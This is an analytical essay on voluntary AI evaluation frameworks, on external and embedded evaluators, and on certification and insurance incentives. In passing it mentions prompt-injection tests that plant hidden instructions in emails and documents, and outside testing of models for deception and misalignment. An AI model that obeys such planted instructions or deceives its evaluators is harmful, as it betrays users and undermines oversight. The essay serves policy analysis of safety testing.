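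This helps explain why NIST treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. If the only aim is a more certain average, spending five times as much helps fairly little here. The Princeton researchers want to measure consistency, which a single run can't show. The two positions are compatible once the evaluator has said what the test is for. So when a framework leaves open what is being tested, it is hard to be specific about the procedure too.

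Under the Code, a company's report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This minimum is precise but not demanding. If the company had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If it had graded 1% wrongly, the chance would be about 5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and much of the rule's value probably comes from that power.

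### Who tests, and when

Of these texts, the Code is by far the most specific about testers. It requires a company's own evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. Suitable qualifications include, for example, a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The teams must get enough computing power, staff and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

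The company must also bring in independent external evaluators. They need expertise in the risk and in model testing, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The company has to give them adequate access and time. It can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, because it might otherwise learn the questions and train the model to do well on them.

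A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company also chooses its own evaluators, though it must explain its choice. How independent the evaluations are in practice depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "adequate", a word that appears throughout these provisions.

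After release, companies must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, unless the model counts as similarly safe. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

By comparison, the network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators but doesn't specify who qualifies as one, what access a developer should give them, or who should pay. NIST's practices are the same whether the developer or an outsider tests the model. A company could follow either guide in full without giving any outsider access to its model.

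The Code is also the only framework that ties tests to points in a model's life. Companies must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, and update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The network gives a sensible order of work, such as small trial runs before the full one, but no schedule.

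### Pass marks and consequences

So far the detail has mostly been about procedure. NIST's draft tells evaluators to qualify claims based on their results, but it doesn't give a score at which a model becomes acceptable. The network's guide excludes interpretation altogether. These two guides are weak evidence for a general pattern, though, because they were written to cover running tests.

The Code is a better test of the idea because it covers the whole process of managing risk, including deciding what risk is acceptable. It leaves that decision to the companies. Under Measure 4.1, each company must define measurable tiers of risk for its models, based on what the models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also add an "appropriate" safety margin and justify the whole scheme to the AI Office.

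Two companies could therefore get identical results from identical models and reach opposite decisions. One might set its limit at a model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and the other at a model that can guide the novice through every step. If the AI Office accepted both justifications, both companies would comply with the Code.

The consequences, however, are quite specific. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, under a threshold it sets itself. If it doesn't, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risks again.

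Samwald and colleagues come close to setting a pass mark themselves in one place. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Lower scores are better because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The company must also have no reason to expect new kinds of risk or a material increase in existing ones. If both conditions hold, the company can skip the external evaluation before release and some of the reporting.

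The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through a full assessment. This presumably prevents a company from accepting slightly more risk with each new model. But the comparison can only show that a model is about as safe as an existing one. The company again mostly judges for itself whether the existing model was safe enough.

AILuminate looks more like a real counterexample. MLCommons describes its job as turning the broad objectives of standards bodies into "precise, actionable metrics". Version 1.0 put more than 24,000 prompts to chatbots across 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate, and used AI models to judge whether each response broke the rules. MLCommons kept half of the prompts secret for official tests, so that developers couldn't train on them. It then gave each system one of five grades:

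| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate came from some of the safest small models that were openly available. If those models broke the rules in 1% of their responses, a system that broke them in 120 of 12,000 responses would be graded Good, and one that broke them in 400 would be graded Poor. A system would need to break them in fewer than 12 responses to be graded Excellent.

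These numerical limits, labeled with words like "Good" and "Poor", show that a voluntary framework can specify what result is acceptable. But MLCommons doesn't attach consequences to the grades. A developer can sell a system graded Poor, and the benchmark doesn't specify which grade is enough for a given use. MLCommons asks how reliable an AI system would have to be ("how many nines") before anyone trusted it to inspect an oil pipeline, but doesn't give an answer.

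AILuminate defines the grades but leaves it to others to decide what follows from them. The Code specifies the consequences of missing a pass mark but lets companies set the mark themselves. None of the four voluntary texts includes both an independent pass mark and a consequence for missing it.

A framework could set a pass mark. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems have to meet specific reliability targets before they enter service, and that the targets depend on how bad a failure would be. They would like something similar to inform decisions about AI. They also note that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose work a person checks, but far too low for one that acts alone. A pass mark for AI would therefore have to depend on how the system is used, and a general guide to benchmarks isn't written for a particular use.

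A buyer knows how the system will be used and can supply the missing half. A bank could require in its contract that its customer-service chatbot keep a grade of at least Good on AILuminate, and reserve the right to cancel if the grade drops. If the contract also set how often to repeat the test, the bank would have answers to all six questions. It would still be relying on MLCommons's choice of reference models to define what is safe enough, and none of the 12 categories covers whether the chatbot gets account balances right.

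## What counts as adoption

A company that puts a framework's name on its website has adopted it in some sense, and so has a company that delays a product because of a bad result on the framework's tests. Anyone who wants to explain why companies adopt frameworks has to know which of these happened. Six degrees of adoption are worth separating:

1. **Endorsing.** The company signs the framework or supports it publicly.
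2. **Citing.** It refers to the framework when it describes its own work, for instance in a model's documentation.
3. **Running the tests.** It carries out the evaluations in the way the framework describes.
4. **Reporting in the framework's form.** It gives the details the framework asks for, such as the number of attempts, so that others can interpret the results.
5. **Accepting outside checks.** It lets people it doesn't employ run tests or inspect its own.
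6. **Letting results change a decision.** It delays, restricts or alters a model because of a test result, and would not have done so otherwise.

The list runs roughly from the least to the most demanding degree of adoption, but companies don't have to go through it in order. A developer might cancel a release because of a private test and never publish anything. Some degrees are also easier to observe than others. Anyone can see an endorsement or a citation, but test runs and release decisions happen inside the company, and the public mostly learns about them from the company itself.

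### Stopping at a citation

In September 2023, Salesforce signed voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from AI companies, including one to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their AI systems. Salesforce later said it had done this through its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Salesforce did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. They gave the company no points for this commitment or for red-teaming.

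The public record shows only that Salesforce endorsed and cited these two commitments. It may have done more in private, and it did better on some of the other commitments. Salesforce would have earned a point if the bounty's rules had included one sentence bringing AI systems into scope.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories: 15 companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The results are as of the end of 2024 and are now out of date, but the method is still useful.

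The three-page White House text contained eight commitments but no criteria for deciding whether a company had met them. The researchers therefore broke it into 30 indicators, each worth one point or none. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks listed in the text. A company got the point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

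Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had released, and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. That level of agreement is modest, since two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, at 13.3%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

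| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by third parties | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The highest of these figures is misleading. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, so the watermarking commitment didn't apply to them, but they still received full marks. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

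The lowest figure is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 17% and its results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir's score for weight security. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but the results table gives it all three.

All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Seven had shown that they did internal red-teaming and eight external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they covered all the listed risks. Companies seem to have complied most where they already had commercial reasons to.

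A score of zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so the ranking partly measures openness. A point doesn't always mean much either. Meta earned one for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps because the text of the commitment didn't define what would be enough.

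### Reporting on elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked more closely at how developers report their tests. It compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation, for one model each, with the EU Code's provisions on elicitation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed some of their methods. Anthropic reported results with five attempts on a virology test, and said it had improved its prompts by studying failures and had tested versions of the model that don't refuse requests. OpenAI reported results with 12 attempts on hacking challenges. Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry was "Not Mentioned".

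Even the better disclosures had gaps. OpenAI's documentation mentioned custom training, scaffolding and prompting but did not specify which evaluations used which technique, so readers couldn't always tell whether OpenAI had tried hard enough when testing for a particular danger.

The comparison shows that outsiders could begin to judge the elicitation of only three of the eight developers. It doesn't show who complied with the Code, because companies that sign the Code report their elicitation methods to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public. xAI, which signed the Safety and Security chapter, could therefore have met the requirement without publishing anything. Meta and the three Chinese developers hadn't signed, and some of the models, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, came out before the Code did.

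### Outside checks in late 2026

Developers have let outsiders test their models for several years. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since it launched GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception and hacking ability, among other things. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests usually come too late. It points out that outsiders often saw only the final version shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo Research was preparing to offer embedded evaluations at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning doesn't depend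 on that interest.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each developer has therefore negotiated its own terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto publication.

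OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms.

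| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Public report under Transluce's editorial control |
| Redactions | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
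| What the assessor may disclose about them | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Two further restrictions at OpenAI could matter a lot. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The committee could therefore learn of a serious problem in an unreleased model that the public isn't told about.

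Transluce accepts no payment for the work and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

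In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary but considers it well short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since OpenAI has accepted outside checks, but less extensive ones than it had endorsed.

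Two METR reviews of Anthropic's work illustrate how redaction can work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen far more information for this study and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

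The earlier reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they probably had less to redact. Deeper access gives an assessor better grounds for a conclusion, but readers may have to take more of that conclusion on trust. METR's right to describe what was missing helps, because readers can at least tell how much of the argument they can't see.

The companies also choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select, and proposes a neutral federal body to assign auditors. "Entirely" is too strong, since there are independent tests such as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, but the criticism is mostly fair for closed models.

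Even a good outside check doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which helps people understand a risk, from accountability, which also needs a way to judge whether a company's conduct matches its commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a step towards accountability. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

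A disagreement published in November can't have changed what Anthropic did with its models in July, though it might influence later decisions. The sixth degree of adoption is generally very hard to demonstrate. When a model passes its tests and the company releases it, nobody can tell whether the company would have held it back if it had failed. The best evidence would be a bad result followed by a costly decision that the company had no other reason to make.

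### Whether signing changes what companies do

The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored highest on average. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

Companies that already do the work have the least to lose by signing, so these figures don't show that pledges and associations make companies behave better. OpenAI was already supporting outside tests of its models when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed, so the pledge can't be why those tests began. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices simply fitted the commitments better. They also scored no companies that hadn't signed, so their study can't separate the effect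 of signing from selection, meaning differences in the kind of company that signs.

Adding non-signatories would help, but the study would also need both groups' scores from before the pledge. Suppose that after the pledge, signatories score 70% on some measure of testing and non-signatories score 40%. If the same groups scored 55% and 25% before the pledge, both improved by 15 points and the pledge made no visible difference. If the non-signatories instead started at 35%, they improved by only 5 points, and the pledge might account for 10 of the signatories' 15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the pledge both groups would have improved by the same amount, which is often debatable.

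Andrew King and Michael Lenox made this kind of comparison for the US chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety practices that its members had to promise to follow. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that broke the promise. King and Lenox used the emissions that chemical plants report to the US government to compare members with non-members before and after the programme began.

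King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. If anything, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. More polluting companies were also more likely to be members, the opposite of what one might expect in AI. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions, because companies can enjoy the reputation of membership without doing what membership requires.

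This is only one programme, and it was meant to improve more than emissions. Non-members may also have copied some of its practices, in which case the comparison would understate its benefits. Still, the result should make people cautious about treating a long list of signatories as evidence that a framework works.

The study would be hard to repeat for AI. US law required large chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so King and Lenox had comparable figures for both groups. Nobody has similar figures on how AI companies tested their models before 2023. There are also few frontier developers, and most have signed some voluntary commitment, which leaves hardly any non-signatories for comparison.

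If careful companies are the ones that sign a pledge, a signature is useful information for someone deciding whether to buy from a company, even if signing changed nothing. But a government deciding whether to rely on pledges instead of a law needs to know whether the pledge itself had an effect.

A very specific requirement can help show a framework's influence, because a company would be unlikely to think of it independently. Many developers would test their models thoroughly without the EU Code, so thorough testing by a signatory is weak evidence of the Code's influence. But if a developer that had never shared transcripts started attaching five random samples to each evaluation it sent to the AI Office, the Code would be the obvious explanation.

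## Adoption because buyers and insurers ask for evidence

A company that sells AI usually knows more about its product's faults than its customers do. A hospital can try out a diagnostic model for a week without learning how often it misses rare tumours, or how hard the seller looked for problems. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof described how buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will only pay the price of an average car, so the owners of good cars have less reason to sell. Similarly, AI developers can't charge more for thorough testing if customers can't tell which developers have done it and which only claim to have.

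A certificate, an outside body's statement that a company or product meets specified criteria, can help with this. But it only works as a signal if it is harder for careless sellers to get than for careful ones. Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the signal and employers as the buyers.

### When a certificate is informative

Suppose a certificate is worth $100,000 to a seller in extra sales. A careful seller already tests its product and keeps good records, so getting certified costs it only $40,000. A careless seller would have to spend $150,000, because it must repair the product before an honest auditor will pass it. But if the auditing is lax, the careless seller can skip most of the repairs and get certified for $60,000.

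| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Strict audit | Gains $60,000 | Would lose $50,000, so doesn't apply |
| Lax audit | Gains $60,000 | Gains $40,000 |

The certificate separates careful sellers from careless ones if its value lies between what it costs each of them. If half of all sellers are careful, a buyer picking at random has a 50% chance of getting a careful one. Choosing a certified seller raises that to 100% if audits are strict. With lax audits, every seller is certified, so the chance falls back to 50% even though the sellers have spent $40,000 and $60,000 on certificates.

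Buyers may eventually notice that a certificate is no longer informative and stop paying extra for it, but this could take years if serious failures are rare. Sellers might also keep paying for an uninformative certificate, because a seller without one would look suspicious.

A certification scheme can work even if every seller has the certificate. If the certificate were worth $200,000, the careless seller would apply even under strict auditing, and would repair its product to pass. Buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell the sellers apart, but they would get a safe product from either one. The number of certified companies is therefore a poor measure of whether a scheme works, and it matters much more whether a company can pass without fixing anything.

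MLCommons offers car safety ratings as a precedent for AI. It says that in one large market, the share of cars with five stars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. This looks like the case in which nearly everyone improves enough to pass. But laws and technology also changed over those decades, so the ratings can't explain the whole increase.

### From a standard to an insurance policy

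The test for prompt injection illustrates how a voluntary criterion gains force. In a prompt injection attack, hidden instructions divert an AI system from its user's task. CAISI planted such instructions in GLM-5.2's emails and documents.

1. **Catalogue.** MITRE, a US nonprofit, includes prompt injection in ATLAS, its public list of attacks on AI systems. Nobody has to act on it.
2. **Standard.** The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in July 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it builds on ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, and adds "clear, auditable requirements".
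3. **Questionnaire.** A bank's purchasing team asks sellers whether an outsider has recently tested their agents against prompt injection. A certified seller can attach its audit report.
4. **Contract.** The bank makes the seller promise to keep its certificate, and reserves the right to cancel if the certificate lapses.
5. **Insurance.** The seller's insurer asks about the same test before it offers cover, and relies on the answer.

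In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after the company suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that it protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, so the manufacturer lost its cover because of its answer about a security measure that no law required it to use.

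*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, classifies requirements imposed through procurement as soft law. That fits a buyer's questionnaire, which a seller can ignore if it is willing to lose the deal, but not a signed contract, which is legally binding.

Another reason to get a certificate is that it saves work. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* (whyyoushouldjoin) lists what a start-up must complete to sell AI customer support to the largest companies: custom evaluations, outside red-teaming, legal and policy reviews, and internal security approvals. If 30 customers each demand 40 hours of such work, the start-up spends 1,200 hours on it. A certificate that halved this would save 600 hours, even if every competitor had the same certificate and buyers couldn't use it to tell who was more careful.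 Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue more generally that standards reduce uncertainty and transaction costs between parties, and that market forces mostly drive their adoption.

In October 2026, the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group announced that its new certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" reviews that take months, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026). This is an advertising claim, and a bank's security team would probably still ask questions before accepting the certificate.

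Buyers' demands seem to be one of several reasons organisations adopt standards in general. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses from organisations that use standards. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting them, while regulation and supplier requirements helped to justify using them day to day. Most respondents were European organisations or small and medium-sized companies, and respondents may prefer to cite quality rather than say a customer required the standard.

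### ISO/IEC 42001

Aventra's certificate was for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to run part of its work. The standard requires a company to show that it can assess and reduce risks, document its data properly and communicate clearly with customers. An independent auditor can verify this.

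Under the six questions about specificity, the subject of ISO/IEC 42001 is the organisation, not the model. An auditor might check that a company has a process for testing its chatbot and follows it, but the standard doesn't set a score the chatbot must reach.

A certificate also has a limited scope. Amazon Web Services got one in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS reports that it passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings, but customers of its other AI services can't rely on that certificate.

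Few organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate so far. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026, and Aventra's press release in October put the number below 400. Both figures are unofficial. The annual ISO Survey, which counts certificates from accredited certifiers, only began to cover ISO/IEC 42001 in its latest edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* gives 739,390 certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, or roughly 2,000 for every organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Part of the difference is explained by age, since ISO 14001 dates from 1996.

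Many more companies say they follow the AI standard informally. In research by BSI, the British standards body, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with it. Those steps can range from a single meeting to a full internal review, and they give a buyer nothing to check.

Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* lists Anthropic (certified in January 2025), Snowflake (June 2025) and ServiceNow (December 2025). But sellers may get certified because they hope buyers will care, so Microsoft's supplier programme is better evidence of actual demand. It asks some suppliers of AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Many more buyers would have to do the same before the certificate became a general condition of doing business.

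### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is closer to an evaluation framework, because its audits include tests of the AI agent itself. According to LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, certified organisations undergo an audit of their policies, controls and technical safeguards, with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The tests cover prompt injection, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts). Quarterly testing matters because a developer can change an agent's behaviour in an afternoon by replacing its underlying model.

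*AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by the certificate holder Fin, describes what a company receives at the end of the process: a certificate, a full audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website and sales material. The report is far more useful to a careful buyer than the badge because it shows whether the tests resemble the buyer's own use of the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also marks certified companies in its STAR Registry, a public list of providers and their security credentials.

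A reliable count of adopters is harder to find for AIUC-1 than for ISO/IEC 42001. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists UiPath, ElevenLabs, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that gave technical advice on the standard. More than 100 security executives from large companies also contributed. Their involvement probably made the standard more relevant to buyers, but some of the first companies to pass the test had helped design it.

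AIUC also sells insurance, and its founders see the two businesses as connected. One founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. In theory an insurer is a very good judge of tests, because it loses money if it relies on a bad one. An insurer can charge less to cover an agent that has passed a test, or refuse to cover one that hasn't.

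There is some evidence that companies adopt frameworks to satisfy insurers. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its AIUC-1 certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time. This is one company's account of its own policy, so it doesn't show that insurers generally insist on AIUC-1. Mindgard describes certification and insurance as separate products, and says a company may buy insurance after it is certified.

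A partnership from October 2026 could have a larger effect. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, developed SOC 2, a report in which an accountant examines a company's security controls. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for these reports. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. If it succeeds, purchasing departments will receive tests of AI agents in a form they already know how to handle, and could start asking for them without learning much about AI.

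### How card networks made a private standard unavoidable

Payment card security shows how much private contracts can require. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB had separate security rules for businesses that handled their cards until 2004, when they agreed on a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In most places no law requires a shop to follow it, although Nevada has written it into state law.

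The card networks contractually require banks to make their merchants comply with the standard, and the banks put this requirement into the agreements under which merchants accept cards. Merchants that process more than six million Visa transactions a year generally need an annual on-site assessment. Smaller merchants can usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

PCI DSS is very detailed. It requires many businesses to have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems at least every three months, and a scan normally fails if it finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher on a ten-point severity scale. Businesses must also install critical security updates within a month. The standard sets an independent pass mark, and the contracts impose a consequence for missing it. None of the four voluntary AI texts compared earlier had both.

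After hackers broke into the network of the shoe and clothing retailer Genesco in 2010, for example, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13.3 million, and the banks collected the money from Genesco under their contracts. Visa did not have to take Genesco to court first, because it could charge the banks. Genesco then sued Visa, arguing among other things that it had not broken the rules.

Even so, an unavoidable assessment doesn't make companies secure. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed its assessment in 2008, the same year thieves were stealing data on about 130 million cards from its network. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of organisations maintained full compliance in 2019. Many companies evidently prepare for the assessment and then stop keeping up with the requirements.

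This arrangement would be difficult to copy for AI. A shop that refuses to comply with PCI DSS risks losing the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive, but a developer without AIUC-1 can still sell to any of the thousands of buyers who don't ask for it. No group of companies stands between AI sellers and their customers as the card networks do between shops and shoppers. The big cloud platforms come closest, but several of them develop AI models themselves, and developers can also sell directly.

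The card networks and their banks also had a strong interest in the outcome, because card fraud costs them money. An AI buyer has a financial reason to prevent only some of the risks. A bank loses money if an attacker tricks its chatbot into revealing account details, but it loses nothing extra if the underlying model helps a stranger make a biological weapon. I therefore expect buyers to demand many tests for prompt injection and very few for weapons. Insurers won't demand the missing tests unless their policyholders could be held liable for the harm.

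### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Signalling explains why a seller might want a certificate, but not why sellers would share one instead of each advertising its own tests. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain the sharing in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) by treating voluntary programmes as clubs. A club good is something members can share without using it up and non-members can be kept from using. Here, that good is the programme's reputation. A buyer who trusts ISO 14001 doesn't need to study each factory's environmental policy, so joining is worth more to a factory than doing the same things alone.

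A voluntary programme has to attract companies and also stop them from shirking. Demanding standards improve its reputation but put companies off. A member can then enjoy that reputation while skipping the work, and its failures damage the other members. Potoski and Prakash call the tools for preventing this "swords". A programme with a strong sword has outside audits, publishes the results and punishes members that fall short. Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001's sword weak because it has audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results.

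Two 2005 studies of ISO 14001 tested whether a voluntary standard with weak enforcement can be effective. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* studied more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. The studies controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and used statistical methods to allow for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. Unlike random assignment, these methods can't completely rule out such selection effects.

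This result is more encouraging than King and Lenox's finding that Responsible Care members improved no faster than other chemical companies. Responsible Care had no outside audits in the period they studied, so the two results fit quite well with the theory that members shirk unless someone checks on them. But the two programmes are in different industries and differ in many other ways that could also explain the results.

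The ISO 14001 evidence is especially relevant to ISO/IEC 42001 because both standards specify how an organisation manages something without setting the result it must achieve. ISO 14001 doesn't limit a factory's emissions, yet certified factories seem to have reduced them, perhaps because a company that has to write down its risks and assign someone to them will fix some of them. But those factories also had a regulator with legal limits and inspectors, which gave them definite targets. Most AI developers have no equivalent limits on how their models may behave, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its own procedures perfectly even if it had set itself very easy targets.

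### Shopping for an easy certifier

Club theory also shows that members have conflicting incentives. Collectively they want strict audits, which protect the certificate's reputation, but each member would like a lenient auditor for itself. Since the seller usually chooses and pays the auditor, it can pick whichever one is easiest to satisfy. If enough sellers do this, the cost of passing falls towards the $60,000 in the earlier example and the certificate stops being informative.

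A careless seller can get certified without a corrupt auditor by trying several certifiers. Suppose the seller has a 20% chance of passing with each one, the results are independent, and each attempt costs $10,000. If a certificate brings in $100,000, an attempt is worth $20,000 on average, so it pays to keep trying. Five attempts give the seller about a 67% chance of passing at least once, and customers will never hear about the failures.

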